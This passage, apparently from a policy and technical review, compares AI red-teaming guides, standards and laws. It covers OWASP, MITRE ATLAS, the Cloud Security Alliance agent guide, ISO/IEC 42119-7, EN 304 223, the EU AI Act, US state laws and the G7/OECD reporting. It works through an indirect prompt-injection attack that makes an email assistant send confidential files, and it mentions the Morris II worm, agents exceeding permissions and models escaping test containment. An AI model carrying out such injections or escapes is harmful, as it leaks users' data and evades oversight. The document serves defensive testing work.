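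For the seventh phase, the draft included pass@k as well as the attack success rate. In this setting, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. The draft also used recall (the share of real cases that a detector catches) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake), which together can show whether a filter stops attacks without blocking ordinary work.

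### How the manual differs from the 2025 guide

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (January 2025) divides the work by part of the system. Testers look at the model, then the guardrails and data around it, then the wider software, and finally the product in use by people and other agents. OWASP called the guide a primer and promised practical procedures later. The manual is much closer to a procedure because a team can follow its phases in order.

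The 2025 guide's checklists contain more than 200 unranked items. A company that rents its model couldn't do some of them, such as looking for clues in the power consumption of the machines that run it. Others are hard to interpret, like "thermal/mechanical prompt attacks", which OWASP never explains.

Some of OWASP's older advice is still useful. It told red teams to check whether their attacks set off alerts, and to report a missing alert as a finding in its own right. It also described a failure that no attacker caused. When testers asked a Japanese carmaker's chatbot in English about legal blood alcohol limits, it answered with the laws of English-speaking countries.

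OWASP recommended trying each attack several times and gave 15 attempts as an example, which is too few to rule out an attack that works only occasionally.

OWASP gave repairs less attention in 2025, listing retesting among the steps but leaving most of the fixing to other teams. The 2026 draft also requires the red team to give defenders a way to detect each attack that worked. A team could sensibly follow the manual's order of work and use the guide's four parts to check that it hasn't spent all its time on the model.

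### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a catalogue and doesn't include instructions for running a red-teaming exercise. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how hackers behave.

ATLAS has three main kinds of entry. Tactics are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Techniques are ways of achieving those aims, and each has an identifier, such as AML.T0051.001 for indirect prompt injection. Case studies describe how techniques are combined in real attacks or researchers' demonstrations. One covers Morris II, a self-copying prompt that researchers used in 2024 to show how an attack could spread between AI email assistants.

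ATLAS is easier to plan from than NIST's taxonomy because it follows the course of an attack, while the taxonomy sorts attacks by their properties. A red team can go through the tactics one by one and pick the techniques that could work against its target. It marks each technique as tested, ruled out or postponed, with a reason, and afterwards labels its findings with the technique identifiers. According to the testing firm SecureLayer7, people who monitor for attacks already understand identifiers of this kind, so they can match a finding to their own detection rules.

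A team can complete an ATLAS plan and still have little evidence that its system is secure. Trying each technique once covers the whole catalogue, but a single technique, such as indirect prompt injection, includes both crude and highly skilled attacks. ATLAS entries also come from attacks that someone has already carried out or demonstrated, so the catalogue lags behind inventive attackers. A careful team would record how many times it tried each technique and keep some time for ideas that aren't in ATLAS.

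### The Alliance's guide to testing agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) deals with AI agents. Huang (2025), its lead author, worked with about 50 contributors and reviewers, and the Alliance published it jointly with OWASP's AI Exchange, a sister project of the one behind the manual. The guide sorts threats into 12 categories. For an assistant that reads email, they lead to questions like these:

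| Threat category | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Can an outsider give it commands or use permissions it should have given up? |
| Checker out of the loop | Does a person find out in time to stop a risky action? |
| Critical system interaction | Can it reach systems where a mistake would do serious damage? |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can an email change what it is trying to do? |
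| Hallucination exploitation | Can somebody get it to act on an invented fact? |
| Impact chain and blast radius | What else could an attacker reach through it? |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Can a false document change its answers? |
| Memory and context manipulation | Can private data or an attacker's instructions carry over into another session? |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Does it trust other agents too readily? |
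| Resource and service exhaustion | Can a flood of requests stop it or run up costs? |
| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Could a tampered library or outside service compromise it? |
| Untraceability | Can investigators tell what it did and on whose authority? |

The main addition is attention to permissions and how they change over time. In one test, testers give an agent extra access for a single task, then check whether it can use that access for something else or keeps it after finishing. Other tests examine human supervision of the agent. Testers delay a person's response to a warning to see whether the system alerts somebody else, or cut off the usual channel to see whether a backup works. These supervision tests don't need an attacker, so they can also show what would happen if an agent overstepped its limits on its own.

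Permissions are worth examining. OWASP's 2025 guide cites attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers presented at a security conference in 2024. Most of these attacks exploited weak search permissions and didn't need a flaw in the model.

Huang's guide is written for experienced testers and leaves threat modeling, risk ranking and detailed repair planning to other documents. Huang warns that some of the methods are "emerging practices rather than established standards" and may need tools that developers are still building.

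### An engagement that uses all three

The company with the email assistant can combine these documents. Suppose the assistant reads a customer's office email, searches shared files, sends replies and keeps notes between sessions, using a model the company rents from a larger developer. The company is most worried that an outsider's email could make the assistant give away private files.

The company bases the scope of its test mainly on OWASP's material. According to the software firm Respan, OWASP's 2026 Top 10 begins with prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than it needs), all of which apply to this assistant. OWASP has a separate list for agents, and the company follows its advice to read both lists because the assistant has tools and a memory. The company's rules of engagement restrict testers to a copy of the product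 with invented mailboxes. Testers must stop and phone a named manager if they come across real data.

Following the Alliance's guide, the company lists the assistant's permissions and discovers that it can search every shared file, although most tasks involve only one project. The assistant can also send anything to saved contacts without approval, though it asks before sending to anyone else. ATLAS adds less at this stage, but its Morris II case study helps the security manager persuade executives that the threat is realistic.

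To plan the test, the team uses ATLAS to lay out each stage of the attack, in which an outsider gets a message into the mailbox and the assistant follows the instructions in it, finds a confidential file and sends it out. The team chooses techniques for each stage and rules out those that need access to the model's training. From the Alliance's guide, it adds tests of the approval step, the assistant's notes and its activity logs. It follows OWASP's phases for the order of work. Before starting, the team decides to make 200 attempts with each promising attack.

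**Report.** One finding might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An email from a saved contact can make the assistant send that contact a confidential file |
| OWASP Top 10 | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Goal and instruction manipulation; checker out of the loop |
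| Files sent without approval | Saved contacts, 8 of 200 attempts; other senders, 0 of 200 |
| Alerts | None |
| Severity | High |
| Repairs | Require approval before sending any file; limit searches to the current project; add an alert |
| Retest with a saved contact | 0 of 200 attempts |

The attack success rate for saved contacts is 4%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who took over a contact's account and sent 50 such emails would have an 87% chance of getting at least one file. The repair almost certainly helped, because 200 failures in a row would be very unlikely at the old rate. But the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the company should keep the attack as a regression test.

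The three sets of labels describe the same event, and a customer may ask for any of them. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) helps translate labels by linking 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to 25 other frameworks, including ATLAS. But an engineer would learn more from the success rates and the exception for saved contacts than from any of the labels.

### The part vendors play

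Companies that sell AI security play a large part in writing these guides. The Alliance's guide began as an internal project at DistributedApps.ai, where Huang (2024) said in *Book Introduction* that he was chief executive. Adversa AI, a red-teaming company, says in its article *CSA’s Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* that it contributed to the guide. NeuralTrust says that one of its jailbreak techniques appears in the appendix of OWASP's manual. Microsoft and other companies helped MITRE create the forerunner of ATLAS.

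OWASP's 2025 guide names more than 100 organisations as supporters, many of them security firms. One of these firms, Praetorian, uses the project's list to guide one of its services. OWASP says the project is vendor-neutral and that sponsors, who help pay its costs, get no special say in how it runs.

Vendors can contribute useful experience to these guides because they test many systems and see attacks that a single company might never encounter, but they also benefit when a guide recommends more testing. OWASP's 2025 advice included spending on tools, datasets and outsourcing to expand red teaming. That may be right for a bank, but a small firm may not need all of it. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists a guide to help buyers judge companies that sell red teaming or automated tools for it.

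The guides also overlap too much to count as independent confirmation of each other. OWASP's 2025 guide included an early version of the Alliance's 12 categories, and Huang and several others worked on both documents.

### How well the guides suit frontier models

All three sources cover deployed applications well but dangerous capabilities poorly. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* page names five things to test: prompt injection, jailbreaks, excessive agency, data extraction and attacks that spread between agents. None of these tests measures how much a model could help somebody build a weapon. OWASP's 2025 guide barely mentions chemical or biological threats. It includes checks on whether a model will help with cyberattacks, but doesn't compare that help with what an attacker could do without the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide excludes general model testing, and MITRE's ATLAS is mainly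 about attacks on AI systems.

OWASP has studied dangerous capabilities in a separate guide, the *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), which reports tests in which AI attacked live targets, either with a person guiding it or by itself. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attack required but did not eliminate it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. These tests are much closer to the capability tests in NIST's misuse draft, although they cover only cyberattacks.

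Frontier developers still have good reason to use the security guides, because they sell agents as well as models. Mapping the whole product, as OWASP recommends, would help them find combined attacks like the one on ChatGPT Agent. For biological and chemical risks, they would need NIST's draft or the Forum's briefs, along with testers who know the science.

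## International standards and laws that call for adversarial testing

The guides from OWASP, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance are voluntary, and so are formal standards unless a contract or a law refers to them. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to carry out adversarial testing. An international specification for AI red teaming is still in preparation.

### How the ISO/IEC specification is made

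The red-teaming specification that Korea's ETRI proposed is Part 7 of a series on testing AI, with the number ISO/IEC TS 42119-7. According to the scope statement of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, it will give guidance on:

- terms and definitions
- risks, objectives and routes of attack, and when red teaming is suitable
- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise
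- documenting and reporting the findings
- fitting red teaming into the life of an AI system

The guidance will apply to every type of AI system, whatever technology it uses. It will probably stay fairly general, because the same text would cover both a bank's fraud detector and a chatbot.

Two ISO/IEC committees share the work, SC 42 on AI and SC 7 on software engineering. Their joint testing group, JWG 2, writes the drafts. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) names a convenor from each committee, both nominated by the British standards body. It also lists 49 countries as full members of SC 42 and 26 as observers.

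Member countries first vote on a proposal for a project of this kind. The working group then writes drafts and collects comments until the text is ready for a final vote. Part 7 entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, which means only that ISO had registered the project. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. Part 7 does not appear to have reached a final vote by early December.

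Part 2 of the series was published on 3 November 2025, after voting on its final draft ran from 9 June to 4 August. If a vote on Part 7 opened now and went at the same pace, the specification would come out in spring 2027.

A technical specification needs support from two-thirds of the committee members who vote. ISO (2026) requires at least 75% of voting member bodies to approve a full international standard, first as a draft and then as a final draft. The lower threshold suits a subject that is changing quickly, although a technical specification carries less authority than a full standard.

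ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, will cover quality and safety assessments of systems that generate text from prompts. It limits its red teaming to attacks made through prompts.

### Red teaming as a software test

Part 7 is supposed to align its methods with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, the general series on software testing, "as appropriate". This would put into practice CISA's argument that AI red teaming belongs within established software testing. The series covers processes for setting an organisation's testing policy, managing a particular test, and running the system and recording what happens.

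ISO and IEC haven't published the text of Part 7, so its exact mapping is unknown. For the company with the email assistant, the existing processes would translate roughly like this:

| Software-testing process | What the red team would do | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational policy | Decide which products need red teaming and who can approve a release | Test policy |
| Strategy and planning | Write the threat profile; choose the testers, their access and the number of attempts | Test plan |
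| Design | Turn the threat profile into attacks and define success | Test cases and procedures |
| Environment and data | Set up a copy of the assistant with invented mailboxes | Environment and data requirements |
| Execution | Attack the assistant and log every attempt | Execution log |
| Incident reporting | Describe each attack that worked | Incident reports |
| Monitoring and control | Check progress and move hours to promising attacks | Status reports |
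| Completion | Summarise the results and keep successful attacks for retesting | Completion report |

The execution log may be the most useful of these records because it includes the failed attempts, which the team needs to calculate an attack success rate.

The design step fits less well because software testers usually write down in advance what the program should do in each case, while a red team often decides what to try next based on the last response, as in the Japanese exercise. But the 29119 processes also allow unscripted testing. The company could give its testers a goal and a time limit, let them explore, and have them write up each promising attack as a procedure afterwards.

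The word "incident" could also cause confusion. Software testers use it for any unexpected result during a test, while the US agencies' October practices use "control incident" for an agent that takes significant actions beyond its limits. A company applying both documents would need separate names for the two, or a manager might mistake a routine finding for an emergency.

None of this establishes how much testing is enough. Part 7's scope statement doesn't mention how much testing to do, and the proposal for Part 8 explicitly excludes figures such as a minimum number of prompts. The planning process would at least require the company to choose its own figure before it sees the results.

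### The European security standard

Companies can already use a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the wording of each provision on testing determines whether the test is required or only recommended.

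| Situation | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model, application or system | Test it as part of a security assessment | Share the findings with the organisations that will run it |
| An organisation puts an AI system into service | Test it first, with the developer's support | |
| Either of them carries out security tests | | Use independent testers with relevant technical skills |
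| Either of them plans to use a model that is already on the market | Run evaluations of it again | |
| A developer makes a major update | | Treat it as a new version and repeat the security tests |

Suppose a law firm buys the email assistant. The company that built it has to test it before release and evaluate the model it rents instead of relying on the supplier's results. The law firm then has to run its own tests before its staff start using the product, but neither the company nor the law firm has to hire outside testers.

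The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, so a security assessment without any attacks would be hard to justify. But the standard doesn't use the term "red teaming" or specify how long testers should spend, and a few hours of prompt injection might satisfy its wording. It also covers only cybersecurity, so a developer could meet every requirement without checking whether its model would help somebody make a biological weapon.

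*Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), a post for HackerOne, a company that sells AI red teaming, presents repeated testing after major updates as a requirement, but the standard only recommends it. Woolslayer is right that the standard isn't a legal obligation in itself but may still influence audits and purchasing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does make adversarial testing a legal obligation for some providers. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. The company with the email assistant would normally fall outside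 Article 55 because it rents its model.

Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of such testing and calls for, where applicable, a detailed description of how the provider arranged it.

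A provider that did no adversarial testing would therefore break the law. But the Act doesn't specify the number of testers, their hours or their level of access. Its introductory text allows either internal or independent external testing, so the provider's own staff could do all of it.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter focuses on four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Signatories can use red teaming alongside other methods, such as benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people do dangerous tasks. They must give their evaluation teams adequate time, information and access, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where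 appropriate. This goes further than the Frontier Model Forum's advice to give outside assessors only the minimum information they need.

Signatories also have to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators as well as doing their own tests. There are two exceptions:

1. The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one it has already assessed.
2. The company looked for qualified evaluators early enough but couldn't find any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

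The exception for similar models saves effort, but like the Forum's relative assessments, it depends on the older model having been judged correctly. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their models, unless this exception applies.

Before releasing a model, a signatory normally sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report covers the company's evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company includes any available reports from external evaluators, or explains why it didn't use any. The report resembles the written argument that UK AISI recommends, except that a regulator receives it. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

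Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act and has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information from providers. It can now also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require safeguards, restrict a model or order its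 withdrawal from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The government institutes have no such powers over the models they test, and having them would not guarantee the close cooperation that made their voluntary tests productive.

The European Commission's first inquiries concern the safety of testing as much as its quality. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed hacks during tests, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

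Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, The Next Web reported. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and the Act's introductory text calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The Commission seems to have the better argument for the most capable models, because a duty to test before release would mean little if the law didn't apply until release. The Act is much less explicit, however, about keeping tests contained than about requiring thorough ones.

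### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's and about the same as that in Korea's AI Basic Act. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how they assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also explains how they check their safeguards and how they use third parties to assess both the risks and the safeguards. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of these assessments and their results, and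 state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They can leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The law doesn't require red teaming by name. A developer could apparently rely on benchmarks and say so. But if its framework promises two weeks of attacks by outside experts before every release, the developer has to carry them out. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

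This approach lets developers adopt better methods without waiting for the law to change. It also gives them a reason to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate adversarial testing" than a promise of 200 hours of testing. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't solve this, since a vague promise can be true. A duty to report the testers' hours, access and attempts would have helped.

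New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed that June would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor largely replaced these rules with California's approach, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Like California, New York therefore lets developers decide whether to red-team. Its maximum penalty is higher than California's, at $3 million for repeated violations.

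### How a voluntary text becomes binding

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary code of practice that the UK government finalised in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, which ETSI (2025) announced that April, and then into a European standard in December. Standards bodies across Europe were then due to adopt it, but companies still didn't have to follow it.

The law firm could make EN 304 223 binding on its supplier by requiring compliance in the contract for the email assistant. The supplier would then be in breach if it skipped the tests before release. But that clause alone wouldn't oblige the supplier to use independent testers, which ETSI only recommends, so the law firm would have to add that requirement itself. Buyers may need to take even more care with Part 7 of the ISO/IEC series. According to the scope statements, Part 7 provides "guidance", while Parts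 2 and 8 also provide requirements, so a supplier could have little to comply with under Part 7 unless the contract specified the steps.

California's law requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. NIST's draft misuse guidance is voluntary, but a developer whose published framework says it will follow that guidance when red-teaming safeguards must do so or change the framework. More exact commitments are easier to enforce. NIST often tells developers only to "consider" a step, and a developer could comply by considering the step and rejecting it.

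**The EU code of practice.** Article 55 lets a company rely on an approved code to show that it meets its obligations. A company that signs the code but skips the external evaluation loses that advantage for the part it ignored. The Commission can also approve a code for the whole EU through a further legal act. If a later version of the code cited Part 7, red teams at signatory companies would have a strong reason to use Part 7's procedures.

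Harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, have the strongest effect. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning it is legally presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. A regulator can still challenge the company, but the company doesn't have to prove from scratch that its method was good enough. Companies can legally use other methods, though a cautious company has little reason to do so.

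A European standard doesn't get this status automatically. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's EN 304 223 lists no related directives or regulations. Following the standard may help a company explain its security testing to the Commission, but it doesn't create a presumption that the company has met Article 55. Once published, Part 7 would also need to be adopted at the European level and cited in the *Official Journal*. Until a harmonised standard covers adversarial testing, the code of practice is the most detailed official account of what the Commission expects from a developer's red team.

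## The G7 code of conduct and the OECD reporting framework

The G7's code of conduct for AI developers relies on a public questionnaire, while the EU's code of practice, published almost two years later, is backed by a regulator. The G7 began the work, called the Hiroshima AI Process, at its summit in Hiroshima, Japan, in May 2023. Its leaders welcomed the finished code that October (G7, 2023).

### Red teaming in the code

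The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and lists 11 actions. Two of them, Actions 1 and 3, mention red teaming by name.

Under Action 1, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", so a company that relied entirely on its own staff would not meet this standard. On this point the code goes further than the EU's AI Act. But the G7 gives red teaming only as an example of a testing method, and it doesn't specify how independent the external testers must be or what access they should get.

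The G7 recommends running the tests in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, particularly before release, but it doesn't explain what makes an environment secure. The escapes of summer 2026 showed how important those details are, and Australian and American agencies have since begun to supply them.

Developers should pay attention to seven groups of risks "as appropriate":

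- CBRN weapons, including help for people who don't work for a government
- offensive hacking
- harm to health and safety, for example when a system controls physical equipment
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

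The G7 code's list of risks is wider than the one in NIST's misuse draft. It included self-copying models about nine months before NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets developers choose which risks to test for, so one that tested only for bias and hacking could still say it followed the code.

The G7 asks developers to document their testing, keep technical documentation up to date and try to make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable. It doesn't specify what a record of a red-team exercise should contain.

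Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including the results of red teaming that assessed whether the system was ready to leave development. NIST's draft makes a similar recommendation but limits the detail to what public safety allows. Action 3 has no such limit, so a developer whose testers got the system to help with a weapon would have to infer one.

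Other actions affect red teaming less directly. The G7 encourages developers to consider offering prizes or bounties to outsiders who find weaknesses after release (Action 2). It also says developers should share evaluation reports and information about attempts to bypass safeguards (Action 4), and work with standards bodies when they design tests (Action 10).

### From 11 actions to 39 questions

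In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to develop a way of monitoring the code. The job went to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that had already written principles for AI. It tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025.

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Most of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* call for a written answer of any length. Six bear directly on testing:

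| Question | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|
| 1c | How it tests, for example by red teaming, whether a system is fit to leave development |
| 1e | What measures of risk it uses, with what caveats, and whether it rewards people who report weaknesses |
| 1f | Whether and how it uses independent outside experts |
| 2b | How test results affect what it does about risks |
| 2c | When and how it tests in secure environments, if it does so at all |
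| 3a(iii) | What it publishes, including any red-team results |

The G7 code asks developers to publish their red-team results, but question 3a(iii) of the OECD questionnaire asks only whether their public documents include those results. A company can answer all six questions fully without reporting any results. None of the questions asks for the number of testers, hours or attempts.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can complete the reporting framework if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the first version takes three to four hours.

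The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't check whether the answers are true. The organisation has to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and it should report again every year.

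The OECD can also ask an organisation for supporting information, which stays private, and can remove it from the list of participants for giving false answers or acting contrary to its answers. The OECD does not look for false answers, so removing an organisation for one depends on somebody else finding it.

### Who reported and who stayed out

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025, and there were 25 by the end of the year. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Of the first 24 organisations to report, nine were Japanese and seven American, and three had fewer than ten employees.

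A second version of the questionnaire opened in May 2026. By 30 November, the OECD listed 35 reports under it, 31 of which it had published on 2 October. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations had reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and apparently Google. The 19 newcomers ranged from Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, to RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport.

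Meta and xAI have never submitted a report, although Meta helped design the framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. No Chinese developer is on the list either, and the eligibility rule probably excludes most of them.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when it launched, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Amazon, the Japanese company SoftBank and the French developer Mistral were among those that hadn't. Anthropic wasn't on the list of pledges but reported anyway.

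### What four companies wrote about red teaming

Four large American developers filed reports in April 2025 and answered the same questions in different ways. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives the most figures on testers. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has more on how outside groups worked, and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains most clearly which products get independent testing.

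| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Experts, many from an outside network | One internal team for security and another for content, plus outsiders | A central AI Red Team for high-risk systems; product teams for the rest |
| Automated attacks | Yes, without details | AI agents that look for weaknesses in other AI systems | Tools that vary human-written attacks and score the outputs |
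| Outsiders | The US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and security firms | Subject experts, a government body, public hacking events and a rewards programme | Experts on particular risks, including the most dangerous capabilities |
| Timing | At several stages before release; periodically or after changes | Before launch, with other tests afterwards | Before release |
| Figures on testing | More than 100 outside testers, 45 languages and 29 countries for GPT-4o | Some outside groups worked full time, others one or two days a week | None |

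Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question on red teaming with one sentence that refers readers to a section of the company's website. Anthropic does the same for most other questions. This saves the company from writing everything twice and lets it keep its answers up to date. But Anthropic can edit its website at any time, so the OECD's copy doesn't preserve what the company said about its testing in April 2025.

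OpenAI's figures are impressive, but they are for a model it had released almost a year earlier, and its answer gives nothing comparable for newer models such as GPT-4.5. The answer also includes the useful detail that testers had access for several months to versions at different stages of training and protection.

Google reports that the outside groups testing its Gemini 1.5 model designed their own methods. That is good evidence of independence, although Google doesn't say how many groups took part or how many weeks they worked. It also reports attacking its own systems with indirect prompt injections. The company with the email assistant would find that relevant when choosing a model to rent, but it would need another source for the attack success rate.

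Microsoft established its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team works independently of product developers. But for systems that Microsoft doesn't class as high risk, the developers generally do the manual red teaming, and the company reviews it before launch. This falls short of NIST's suggestion that testers shouldn't be directly involved in developing the same model. Concentrating independent testers on the riskiest products is reasonable, but it makes the initial risk rating very important. The only statistics in Microsoft's answer on testing are about the popularity of PyRIT, its free red-teaming tool.

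None of the four answers includes total hours, the number of attempts or an attack success rate. Readers who want those figures would have to look in the companies' system cards, and both OpenAI and Google refer them there.

Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company outside this group, described a scanner that looks for weaknesses in language models before release and during use.

### What the analyses found

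The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. It wrote that many organisations used AI-assisted tools and adversarial methods such as red teaming, and that organisations combined measurements with expert judgement. It described their methods as "increasingly sophisticated", with larger technology firms further ahead (OECD, 2025).

The first finding is reliable only as a description of what organisations wrote. The word "increasingly" is harder to justify because one round of reports can't show a trend. Differences between large and small companies' answers may also partly reflect how many people each company can spare to write them.

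Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed some of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues examined that problem more closely by reviewing 24 reports, surveying people in the AI field (110 replied) and interviewing some who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third, including Anthropic's, relied heavily on links to other sources, and about a third answered some questions by referring to earlier answers.

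Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of other people's AI. If one company describes its general approach to red teaming and another describes the tests of one model, a reader can't tell which tests more.

Bogen and colleagues still found the framework useful because its flexibility let very different organisations take part, and answering its questions helped some of them improve or coordinate their risk management. They recommended a clearer purpose and audience, and stronger verification of the information.

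### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It is meant to bring in smaller companies, and it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents. The company with the email assistant could now report as an application developer, without having to explain how somebody else trained the model.

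The bigger change for readers is the format of the answers. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but changes some questions and combines multiple choice with written text. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also has fields where organisations can name the tools and metrics they use.

Multiple-choice questions should make the reports easier to compare and leave less room for padding. They could also hide the differences that matter most in red teaming. A company that hired 100 outside testers for several months could tick the same box as one that had three employees test for an afternoon, and readers could tell them apart only from the written text.

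Some of the companies filling in the questionnaire also helped write it. Microsoft worked on version 2.0 through an informal task force led by the OECD, according to IT Brief Australia. Companies know which questions they can practically answer, but they have little reason to propose ones that would embarrass them. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

### Good answers and good testing

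Because the OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports, a company can make its red teaming look thorough by describing it well. The Japanese ministry has published a guide for newcomers that draws common features and best practices from the first round. A small firm could use the guide to improve its testing, or just to write a more convincing answer.

Defenders of the framework can reply that asking every company the same questions exposes gaps even if nobody verifies the answers. The April 2025 reports support this to some extent. OpenAI gave the number of outside testers for one model and Google gave no such number, so a customer or journalist could reasonably ask Google for one. The absence of Meta and xAI is also easier to notice on a public list that includes most of their main American competitors.

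But a company may have done testing that its report leaves out. Anthropic would rank last of the four companies by its answers, although it had already tested its models at length with biosecurity experts and later described its work with the government institutes in detail. The reports are better evidence of how willing a company is to answer in public than of how well it tests. Bogen and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study objected to a proposal to score or rank the reports, and this evidence gives their objection some support.

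The OECD could make the answers more trustworthy by picking a few reports each year and using its existing power to request private evidence, such as a contract with an outside red team or a log of attempts. Companies that object could stop reporting, and the OECD cannot make them continue.

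## What a red-team report should contain and what developers publish

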